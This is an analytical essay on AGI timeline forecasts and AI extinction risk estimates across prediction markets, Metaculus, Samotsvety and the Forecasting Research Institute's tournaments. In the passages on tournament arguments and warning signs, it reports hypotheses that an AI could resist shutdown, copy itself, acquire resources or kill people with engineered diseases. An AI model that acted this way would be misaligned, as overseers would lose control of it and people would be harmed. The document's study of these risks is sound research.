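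For a technical definition of AGI, the closest match is Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, which copies Metaculus's harder question word for word. In April 2026, its 23 traders' mean forecast was 2036. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, Metaculus's forecasters in February gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. This again compares a mean with a median, so the three-year gap doesn't show that Manifold's traders were more cautious. If the Metaculus forecast followed a lognormal curve, a common shape for waiting times, its mean would be around 2040, and Manifold's traders would have expected AGI earlier than Metaculus's forecasters did.

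Forecasters on the two venues may also hold different beliefs, even though the table shows both at about 50%. Metaculus's harder tests include robotics, which Manifold's "any intellectual task" criterion does not require. Someone who gives the Metaculus tests a 51% chance may therefore expect an AI office worker sooner than a Manifold trader does.

### The cost of tying up money

Traders correct a wrong price only if doing so pays better than their other options. Someone who appears to be a Manifold founder called this a "classic problem" in a comment on Astral Codex Ten, because nobody wants to lock up money for ten years.

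Suppose a contract on AGI by the end of 2030 costs 40 cents and a trader thinks the chance is 30%. The trader can buy No at 60 cents for an expected payout of 70 cents, a gain of 17% over four years, or 3.9% a year. Kalshi's fee of about 1.7 cents would reduce the annual return to 3.2%. A safe bond paying 4% would return more, without the 30% risk of losing the whole stake.

More generally, let q be the trader's probability, T the years until the contract pays, and r the annual return the trader requires. The trader buys No only if the price of Yes is above

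1 − (1 − q) / (1 + r)^T

and buys Yes only if its price is below q / (1 + r)^T. Between these two prices the trader does nothing. The table shows the range for a trader who believes 30%, with four years to wait and no fees.

| Required annual return | Yes prices the trader leaves alone |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 29 to 31 cents |
| 4% | 26 to 40 cents |
| 10% | 20 to 52 cents |

The range extends further above 30 cents than below it, because a No contract on an unlikely event costs more than a Yes contract and so ties up more money. The cost of waiting therefore makes it easier for an unlikely event to be overpriced than underpriced. Such overpricing would look like excessive faith in AI progress even if few traders held that faith.

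Interest reduces the problem. Kalshi pays 3.50% on open positions, so an American customer who could earn 4% elsewhere gives up only about half a percentage point a year, as in the first row. But the rate could fall before 2031, and a cautious trader will want extra return for the risk.

The wait for a payout can't explain much of Kalshi's 73% price for an announcement of artificial general intelligence by any company. A sceptic who put the chance at 50% could buy No for 27 cents and expect 50 cents back, a return of about 15% a year. If traders require 4% a year, the wait would deter only those with estimates between 68% and 73%. If the price is much too high, too few sceptics have noticed it or trust how the contract will be resolved. But 73% may be reasonable, since the contract needs only one company to make the claim. The people who know most about a company's plans can't legally correct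 the price by trading, because the rules bar anyone with material non-public information.

The cost of waiting matters more for the gaps between neighbouring dates. Kalshi's prices were 64% before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031, which implies a 7% chance that the first announcement comes in 2029 but only 2% in 2030. A trader who put the chance for 2030 at 5% could buy Yes on "before 2031" for 73 cents and No on "before 2030" for 29 cents. The pair costs $1.02 and pays $2 if the first announcement comes in 2030 and $1 otherwise. The expected gain is 3% over four and a half years, so the trader has little reason to buy it.

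Manifold's prices in April 2025 had the same problem. They implied a pattern that no sensible theory of AI progress predicts: a 13% chance that AGI would arrive in 2029, 1% in 2030, 3% in 2031, 0% in 2032 and 4% in 2033.

Traders have too little to gain on short-term contracts because the markets are small. In June, a Polymarket trader who gave OpenAI a 3% chance of announcing AGI by December could buy No at 88 cents and expect a 10% return in about six months. But the contract had only $78,000 of volume since it opened. Its latest 25 trade entries covered about six days and totaled less than $280, so anyone investing thousands of dollars would probably have moved the price and lost much of the profit.

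### How the dates moved

Anthony (2020) opened Metaculus's weaker question in January 2020, and the harder one opened that August. The table shows how their median forecasts changed over time. Figures for the early years come from Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) and The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, and those for later years come mostly from Metaculus's own question pages.

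| When | Weaker tests | Harder tests | Forecasters, harder tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 2036 | – | – |
| Around 2022 | 2036 | Mid-2057 | – |
| Around 2023 | 2026 | October 2031 | – |
| December 2024 | – | January 2032 | 1,437 |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 | 1,499 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | About 1,800 |
| February 2026 | – | 2033 | Nearly 2,000 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | – | – |
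| July–October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | About 1,900 |

The table leaves out a reversal on the weaker question. Its forecast date moved from 2032 in late 2020 to 2047 by October 2021, then fell to 2036 in spring 2022. The largest change on the harder question came soon afterwards, when the median moved earlier by more than 25 years in about one year.

Since 2024 the median date for the harder tests has moved back and forth by two or three years at a time, which is small compared with the uncertainty forecasters reported. In December 2024, the middle half of the probability on Metaculus spanned about 16 years, from July 2027 to April 2043. By the second half of 2026 it had narrowed to under 9 years, from March 2028 to October 2036.

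Over the same period, Manifold's probability of AGI before 2028 fell from 47% in early 2025 to 34% that April and 15% in May 2026. Metaculus's quartiles for the harder tests imply about 32% in early 2025 and 23% in the second half of 2026. Manifold went from about 15 points above Metaculus to about 8 points below. If the rationalist community's beliefs had kept Manifold's forecasts too high by a steady amount, the gap would not have reversed. The moderator's decision to focus on remote workers may have contributed to the reversal, since it came between the two comparisons.

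### Learning from results, or new forecasters

Some of the movement reflects only the passage of time. Between October 2025 and June 2026, Metaculus's median date for the weaker tests moved from October 2027 to June 2028. The expected wait stayed at two years because the date slipped by as much time as had passed. Forecasters who noticed only that AGI still hadn't arrived could have produced this change.

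Larger movements need another explanation. The forecasting company FutureSearch tracked named individuals, which removes the effect of newcomers. Over 2025, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford both moved their dates later, as did the Metaculus community. Only Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours moved his earlier. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. Since the same people changed their forecasts, mostly in the same direction, shared news probably had an effect. But they also read each other's work, so some of the agreement may be imitation.

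Real-money traders lowered their expectations as well. In early 2025 they gave OpenAI a 24–27% chance of announcing AGI that year. By the end of the year, the price for an announcement in 2026 was 11–15%. The later price may have been lower because traders learned from a year without an announcement, or because those who had bought Yes lost their money and left.

The evidence of an influx of newcomers is strongest for spring 2022, when Metaculus's forecast date for weaker AGI moved six years earlier. The number of forecasters on the question rose from 284 to 354 in about a month, after several striking AI papers came out. *What are the numbers in mind for the super short AGI*, a forum post about short timelines, warned readers to account for an inflow of forecasters.

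Seventy newcomers could have moved the date on their own, because Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight. Under its e^√n rule, the newest 70 of 354 forecasts carry about seven-eighths of the weight. But existing users also update their forecasts after important news, so the newcomers' share of the weight was probably much smaller.

For the same reason, slow growth in the number of forecasters doesn't rule out a newcomer effect. Only 62 people joined the harder question between December 2024 and February 2025, while its median date became 21 months earlier. If the same weights apply to date questions, the newest 62 of 1,499 forecasts would carry more than half the total weight.

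However, newcomers can't all have been enthusiasts. Around 300 people joined between February and October 2025, and the median date moved later by three years. It then moved earlier by more than two years while the number of forecasters grew by about 100. If new arrivals drove both changes, the people who joined in 2025 must have been sceptics and those who joined in 2026 must have been believers. It seems simpler to suppose that people responded to events, although newcomers may have made some of the changes larger.

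Neither explanation fits Manifold's Turing-test question. Manifold displayed an expected year of 2031 in April 2025, 2036 in March 2026 and 2046 in May 2026. The number of traders stayed at about 1,100 throughout, so few new ones can have joined. The ten-year jump in spring 2026 took less than 100,000 mana of trading, and one of Manifold's experienced traders held 121,000. A single user with that much mana could therefore have caused the jump, perhaps after deciding that nobody would ever run the test.

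### What a clean test would need

To show that a crowd's beliefs bias its AGI forecasts, researchers would need to compare two venues' forecasts on the same day for an identically worded question. They would also need to know who took part and what they believed about AI. The question would then have to resolve, because a gap between venues doesn't show which one is wrong.

No published study seems to meet all these conditions. Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question has the right wording, but it has few traders, a different summary statistic and no outcome yet. The contracts on an OpenAI announcement will have an outcome soon, as they close on 31 December 2026. But if OpenAI makes no announcement, a 12% forecast will score 0.014 and a 15% forecast 0.023, which is almost no evidence about which crowd was better. It would take roughly 800 independent questions to tell a true rate of 12%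 from one of 15%, and about 140 to tell 30% from 40%.

AGI arrives at most once under each definition, so researchers would need questions about AI progress that resolve sooner to collect that many outcomes. Those questions would test whether a crowd overestimates progress over the next year or two, but its error in forecasts about 2030 may be different.

Metaculus could test the newcomer explanation without waiting for AGI. It stores each user's forecasts, so it could recalculate the median over time using only people who had forecast before 2022, weighted equally, and compare it with the published forecast. If the two moved together, newcomers would not be the cause. A persistent gap would show how far newcomers had moved the forecast, but not whether they had made it less accurate.

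## Human extinction from AI, in markets and in a paid tournament

Unlike a contract on AGI, a contract on human extinction can't pay its winners, because nobody would be alive to collect. Manifold and Metaculus users forecast extinction anyway, and they disagree widely. In June 2026, Manifold's traders put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity before 2100 at 14%. The question, created by the user Dillard, had 814 traders and a trading volume of about 4.2 million mana.

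Metaculus splits the risk into narrower questions, in which a catastrophe means a fall of at least 10% in the human population within five years. The forecasts in the table come from Metaculus, including its *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) and *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022).

| Metaculus question | Date of forecast | Forecasters | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
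| A catastrophe happens by 2100 | November 2025 | 413 | 35% |
| If a catastrophe happens, AI is the cause | October 2024 | 384 | 30% |
| If AI causes a catastrophe, the population falls by at least 95% | October 2025 | 299 | 26% |
| If the population falls below 400 million, extinction follows within 20 years | November 2025 | 44 | 22% |

Multiplying the four Metaculus forecasts gives a 0.6% chance of extinction from AI. That is consistent with the 1% chance that Metaculus's forecasters gave in November 2025 to human extinction from any cause by 2100. Manifold's price is more than 20 times the 0.6% figure. That figure is very uncertain, though, because the middle half of forecasts on whether AI would be the cause ran from 10% to 67%. Using 10% instead of 30% gives 0.2%, and using 67% gives 1.3%.

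Metaculus's forecasts haven't always been this consistent. *Is it so much to ask*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared a 0.3% chance of extinction by 2100 with an implied 12% chance that the population would fall by more than 95%. Both could be right only if humanity nearly always recovered from such a fall. Different people answer each question, so conflicts between the answers can go unnoticed.

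### Bets that nobody can collect

*Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a LessWrong post, points out that someone who buys Yes on extinction can never win, because they would be dead if the contract paid out. A purely self-interested trader who plans to hold the contract until it resolves should therefore pay nothing for Yes, whether they think the chance of extinction is 1% or 90%.

This suggests that the price should fall to zero, but a self-interested trader has little reason to push it down. At Manifold's price of 14%, a No contract costs 86 mana and pays 100 in 2100. That is a return of about 0.2% a year. Any other investment would also be worthless after extinction, so the trader only has to compare returns in the futures where humanity survives. If r is the annual return available elsewhere and T is the number of years to the deadline, the trader buys No only if the price of Yes is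 above

1 − 1 / (1 + r)^T

The formula for AGI contracts included the trader's own probability of the event, but the formula for extinction contracts does not. With a required return of 4%, a self-interested trader would not trade at a Yes price below 4 cents on a contract that ends in one year, below 32 cents on one that ends in ten years, or below 94 cents on one that ends in 2100. Almost any price can therefore persist, and it need not reflect what self-interested traders believe.

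Other motives set the price. A trader can profit without any extinction by buying Yes at 14%, waiting for alarming news and selling at 20%, which amounts to forecasting other traders' opinions. If all traders were self-interested and knew it, this wouldn't work either, because the last buyer would be left with a worthless contract. But mana has little cash value, so people lose little money by buying Yes simply because they believe it. The LessWrong user Scrooge McDuck wrote in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* that Manifold's extinction markets "trade more like opinion polls". If so, Manifold's 14% reflects traders expressing their beliefs, and in the user survey a third of respondents called AI an existential threat or thought disaster likely.

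Metaculus has a similar problem with points. One user joked that the best strategy is to enter the lowest possible probability, because nobody will be left to deduct points if humanity dies out. Another replied that this incentive hardly matters, because there is perhaps a 1 in 10,000 chance that in 2100 they will be alive, Metaculus will still exist and they will still care about their score. If so, points give forecasters almost no incentive in either direction, and the result depends on their honesty and effort.

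### Proposed repairs

One proposal is for a sceptic to give the worried person money today, which the worried person repays with interest if humanity is still here on an agreed date. Suppose both would normally lend or borrow at 4% a year, and the worried person sees a 20% chance of extinction within ten years. At 4%, the repayment on a ten-year loan of $100 would be $148. The worried person sees only an 80% chance of having to repay, so would agree to repay up to $185, or 6.3% a year. Any rate between 4% and 6.3% suits both sides.

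The bet works for two people who trust each other but would be a poor basis for a market. The sceptic has to trust the worried person to save enough for the repayment while expecting the world to end. Collateral would defeat the purpose, because the worried person wants to spend the money now. A bank loan at 5% would give the worried person much the same deal, since extinction cancels that debt too. The agreed rate also shows only that the worried person thinks extinction is likely enough to make the loan worthwhile.

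Another approach is to bet on events that people would survive. *AI Doom Markets* lists Manifold questions of this kind, such as whether a military operation aimed at slowing AI development will take place by 2030 or 2035, and notes that many have little trading. Most people who won a bet on a catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity could also collect. If an AI catastrophe happens this century, Metaculus forecasters' median date for it is April 2036. Combined with the forecasts in the table, that implies about a 5% chance of one in the next ten years.

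Scrooge McDuck suggested estimating the risk of the worst AI disasters from the frequency of smaller ones, because small plagues and wars are much more common than large ones and their sizes follow a rough pattern. If the frequency of disasters that kill more than x people is proportional to x^(−a), the estimate depends heavily on a. Extinction would kill about 800,000 times as many people as a disaster that kills 10,000, so it would be about 900 times rarer if a is 0.5 and 800,000 times rarer if a is 1. We could not determine a from a few small AI accidents, and an AI that deliberately seized control might not fit the pattern at all.

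Interviews with experts may produce better proxies. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters (people who were highly accurate in earlier tournaments) and drew up 75 questions whose answers should change a person's estimate of AI risk. A market can price such a question properly, but two people who agree on the price can still disagree about what the event implies for extinction.

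Forecasters could also earn money for predicting each other. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments work badly for questions about extinction because feedback comes too slowly. Under reciprocal scoring, people predict the answers of a group of skilled forecasters, and organisers can pay them as soon as that group has answered. Karger and his colleagues ran an experiment on short-run questions with 1,500 members of the public, split into three groups. People paid for predicting superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as people paid for predicting the events, and both groups were more accurate than people who had no incentive.

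For extinction, reciprocal scoring measures the skilled group's consensus more reliably than the risk itself. A forecaster who believes 20% but expects the skilled group to say 1% earns the most by answering 1%. The method also rewards forecasters for repeating any mistake the skilled group shares.

Manifold has a version that pays out only if humanity survives. In *If humanity survives to 2100*, the question's author promises to ask experts in 2100 what probability people should have given in 2023 to extinction, or something worse, from AI before 2075. Its price was 38%, with only 17 traders. Winners could collect, but they would wait as long as holders of the ordinary contract. The experts would also know that humanity had survived, which might lead them to underestimate the earlier danger. One commenter asked what would happen if the question's author died before 2100.

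### Samotsvety's forecast

In September 2022, Samotsvety (2022), a small group of forecasters with strong records, published a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) by 2100. Around then, Metaculus gave extinction from AI by 2100 a chance of about 1.9%. The two figures differ by a factor of about 13, even though Samotsvety had recruited mainly from Good Judgment Open, a similar forecasting site, and had taken a few people from Metaculus itself.

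An AI that took control but left people alive would count in Samotsvety's question but not in Metaculus's. However, Metaculus also gave only a 4% chance to an AI failure that killed more than 10% of humanity. The definitions alone could explain the gap only if about five in six takeovers killed 10% of humanity or less. Samotsvety's members also assumed that no other catastrophe would come before AI was advanced enough to take over, but even a 20% chance of an earlier catastrophe would lower their forecast only to 20%. The two groups probably did disagree about the danger, though by less than a factor of 13.

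Samotsvety's 25% is also less precise than it looks. Eleven people answered, with forecasts from 3% to 91.5%. The organiser dropped the highest and lowest and took the geometric mean of the odds, where a probability p has odds of p / (1 − p). Changing one of the nine remaining forecasts from 5% to 50% would have raised the result from 25% to 32%.

Because some members had joined through social connections and the group leaned towards effective altruism, the organiser published a separate figure of 14% for the five who hadn't been highly engaged in the movement before joining. If we ignore the dropped forecasts, the other six must have averaged about 38%. The five gave a higher probability than the whole group for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy profoundly (86% by 2100, compared with 81%). In this small sample, the members with closer ties to effective altruism thought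 AI was more dangerous, but not that transformative AI was more likely to arrive this century.

Even the 14% is far above the figure from Metaculus. Most of Samotsvety's members had read the Carlsmith report, and the group discussed it over several weekly meetings. The organiser guessed that few Metaculus users had read it. The reading may have informed the group, or discussing one alarming report for so long may have made their forecasts more alike.

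### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In June 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, began the largest attempt to separate knowledge from group opinion. It paid 169 people to forecast threats to humanity and debate them for four months. About half were superforecasters, whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues had identified in earlier tournaments on questions such as foreign elections. The rest were specialists in AI, nuclear war, biological risks or climate change.

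In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, explained how the team found specialists. It wrote to people at universities, companies and think tanks, and asked contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and research assistants checked their expertise. Karger called the result a convenience sample of people willing to spend four months on the project.

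Participants first forecast alone, then in teams of their own kind, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing other teams' work. For short-run questions, the institute held money in reserve to reward accuracy in 2024 and 2030. It used reciprocal scoring for distant dates and gave prizes for good written explanations. It also asked people for their own beliefs about extinction, without rewarding accuracy, and mainly reports those answers. The table gives the medians from a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar. Extinction here means fewer than 5,000 people survive.

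| Forecast about AI | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

Specialists and superforecasters both put the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%, so the specialists weren't more pessimistic about every risk. The two groups differed on risks with no record of past events. But people who worried about one man-made risk tended to worry about the others. Karger suggests that this may reflect a general belief about how fragile the world is, and notes that advances in AI could raise the risk of biological attacks or nuclear war.

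Estimates of small probabilities also depend heavily on how researchers ask for them. When the institute surveyed the public, changing the wording lowered the median estimate of extinction risk from 5% to 1 in 15 million. This is a reason to distrust the exact figures from specialists and superforecasters, but it doesn't explain why the two groups differed, since they answered the same question.

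### The specialists' ties to effective altruism

According to the tournament's report, 42% of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Attending a meetup suggests some interest in the movement, where concern about AI is common. Specialists who worried about AI may also have been more willing to spend four months on a tournament about extinction.

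Samotsvety's figures allow a rough estimate of how much ties to effective altruism could matter. The odds implied by its highly engaged members' forecasts were about 3.7 times those of the other five. If ties had the same effect in the tournament, the gap would be 3.7 times even if every AI specialist had them and no superforecaster did, but the actual gap was eight times. With the actual shares, 42% of specialists and 9% of superforecasters, the expected gap is only about 1.5 times. Samotsvety's figures come from eleven people, and the 42% covers specialists in all fields, so the share among AI specialists may have been higher. Still, the tournament's gap seems too large for effective altruism alone to explain.

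### Four months of argument

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, reported that neither the specialists nor the superforecasters materially changed their views, although the institute had rewarded people for sharing their best arguments. Many more specialists than superforecasters dropped out, so the final figures may understate how much the specialists' views would have shifted.

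Much of the argument was about how an AI could kill nearly everyone. Sceptics thought the logistics would be extremely hard, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little from finding them. They also expected people to defend themselves and governments to keep AI away from critical systems. Worried participants replied that an AI could use engineered diseases, nuclear weapons or technology not yet invented, and would need to succeed only once. They expected companies to hand control to AI for efficiency, and feared that an AI might resist being shut down or improve itself faster than people could respond.

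Karger read some excellent exchanges in the tournament, and others that resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, wrote a critical account of the tournament. *Is it so much to ask* cites his account as support for the suspicion that people with very low estimates don't understand the alignment problem, but acknowledges that this reading might be biased.

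People who were best at predicting others' answers, as measured by reciprocal scoring, gave lower estimates of the risk. Among the top fifth, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI specialists, though only five specialists were in that group. This is weaker evidence for the sceptics than it looks. Superforecasters scored better only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small social group who often discuss forecasts with each other. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the specialists' answers.

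Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were about the long run. Their own forecasts were especially extreme for distant dates but not for near ones. The researchers think people may look for evidence that confirms their views when their forecasts won't be tested soon. The same explanation could apply to confident sceptics, since their estimates for 2100 can't be tested soon either.

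Superforecasters were still concerned about the risk of extinction despite their low estimates. Even a 0.38% chance of extinction justifies a good deal of spending, and when the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the threats, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### Who was right about AI progress

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared the answers with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

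| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results depend on how fast language models improved after 2022, so anyone who underestimated that would miss on every question. Treated as a single surprise, the results favour the specialists' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by about 3 to 1. This is moderate evidence that the specialists knew more about it, though even they had given the olympiad result a probability of under 9%. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, which would be right only if the results were independent.

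A habit of expecting fast change could also explain the specialists' advantage on AI. The climate specialists, who were mostly different people, also expected more progress than outsiders did, but their forecasts were less accurate than those of superforecasters. The climate specialists' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters said $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. Specialists also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual amount was 0.01 million.

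Across the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended current trends. The institute also found no clear link between a person's short-run accuracy and their estimate of extinction risk. We therefore couldn't decide whether to believe 0.38% or 3% by choosing the tournament's most accurate forecasters.

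The tournament's next results are due in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists, and specialists gave 9%. Metaculus forecasters now give about a 50% chance that a system will pass the site's harder AGI tests by the end of 2030, so both groups may again have been far too cautious.

### The later expert panel

In 2025 the institute started a broader panel that surveys experts, superforecasters and the general public every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered in August and September 2025, including 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. The survey also included 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Economists and industry staff have less obvious reasons to join than people who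 signed up to discuss extinction, so the panel's experts may be less self-selected for worry. But more than a third of them work at think tanks, where concern about AI could be part of the job.

That wave included a question on whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematics problems that each carried a million-dollar reward. This is a much harder test of AI than the olympiad medal.

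Later surveys have dealt more directly with the disputed steps between AI progress and catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covered whether AI would speed up its own development, which some experts think could cause an explosion in its abilities. In June 2026, the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported on a survey that repeated a question from summer 2025 for the first time. Repeating questions lets researchers follow the same panel as news arrives, without the newcomers who make Metaculus's AGI dates hard to interpret.

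### What the two camps disagree about

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics to find out why they disagreed. The worried group began with a median 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics with 0.1%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and he thought they understood each other's arguments by the end. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives final figures of 20% for the worried group and 0.12% for the sceptics.

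The two groups nearly agreed about how far AI would advance. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant fields, and the worried group gave 88%. If a catastrophe requires AI that powerful, the sceptics' initial figures imply a 0.1% chance of catastrophe once such AI exists, and the worried group's imply 28%. Almost all of the disagreement was therefore about what powerful AI would do, or what people would do with it. The groups may also have had different AIs in mind, since one that just meets the definition is much less powerful than one that far exceeds it.

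The groups disagreed less about the distant future. The worried group put the chance of a bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Bad outcomes included extinction, as well as cases in which AI at least halved the population and left people much worse off. Many sceptics apparently thought the danger was real but would take longer to arrive, giving people more time to respond.

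The institute hoped to find events before 2030 that would bring the groups' estimates closer together, but even the best one was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. For example, both groups would become more worried if an independent evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, concluded that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. That finding would raise the sceptics' estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only a 1% chance, and without it their estimate would fall only to about 0.09%. The sceptics expected to learn little by 2030 because they didn't expect the warning signs to appear.

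### Knowledge or bias

The case for treating the worried group's beliefs as knowledge is strongest on the pace of AI. AI specialists gave the benchmark and olympiad results two to four times the probability that superforecasters did, and they had less contact with effective altruism than we would expect if a single subculture explained their forecasts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, reports that those least familiar with AI safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Many were highly skilled at machine learning but had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety.

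Worry could also lead to familiarity, since people who find a first article on AI safety convincing are more likely to keep reading than people who find it silly. The survey can't separate the two explanations. The 2023 study comes closer, because its sceptics spent weeks with the arguments whether or not they found them convincing. If ignorance had kept their estimates low, those estimates should have risen a lot, but they rose only from 0.1% to 0.12%. The sceptics' rebuttals had only slightly more effect on the worried group. However, the 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed strongly, so they may have been the people least likely to change their minds.

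Accurate forecasts of AI progress would also resolve only some of the disagreement about extinction. After the tournament, the institute asked participants what they would believe if AGI arrived by 2070. Superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and specialists' rose from 2% to 6%, so the specialists' median fell only from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times. When the institute asked instead about AI that raised world output by more than 15% in a year, specialists gave 3% and superforecasters 1%. A large part of the disagreement concerns whether people could keep control of such systems, and no resolved question has tested that.

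Forecasters with strong records also disagree about the risk. Samotsvety's members had excellent records, and a few were superforecasters, but even those without strong ties to effective altruism put the risk of AI takeover far higher than the tournament's superforecasters put the risk of extinction or mass death. On the evidence so far, AI specialists deserve more weight than superforecasters on how soon powerful AI will arrive, but neither group has a record that would justify preferring its estimate of whether AI will kill everyone.
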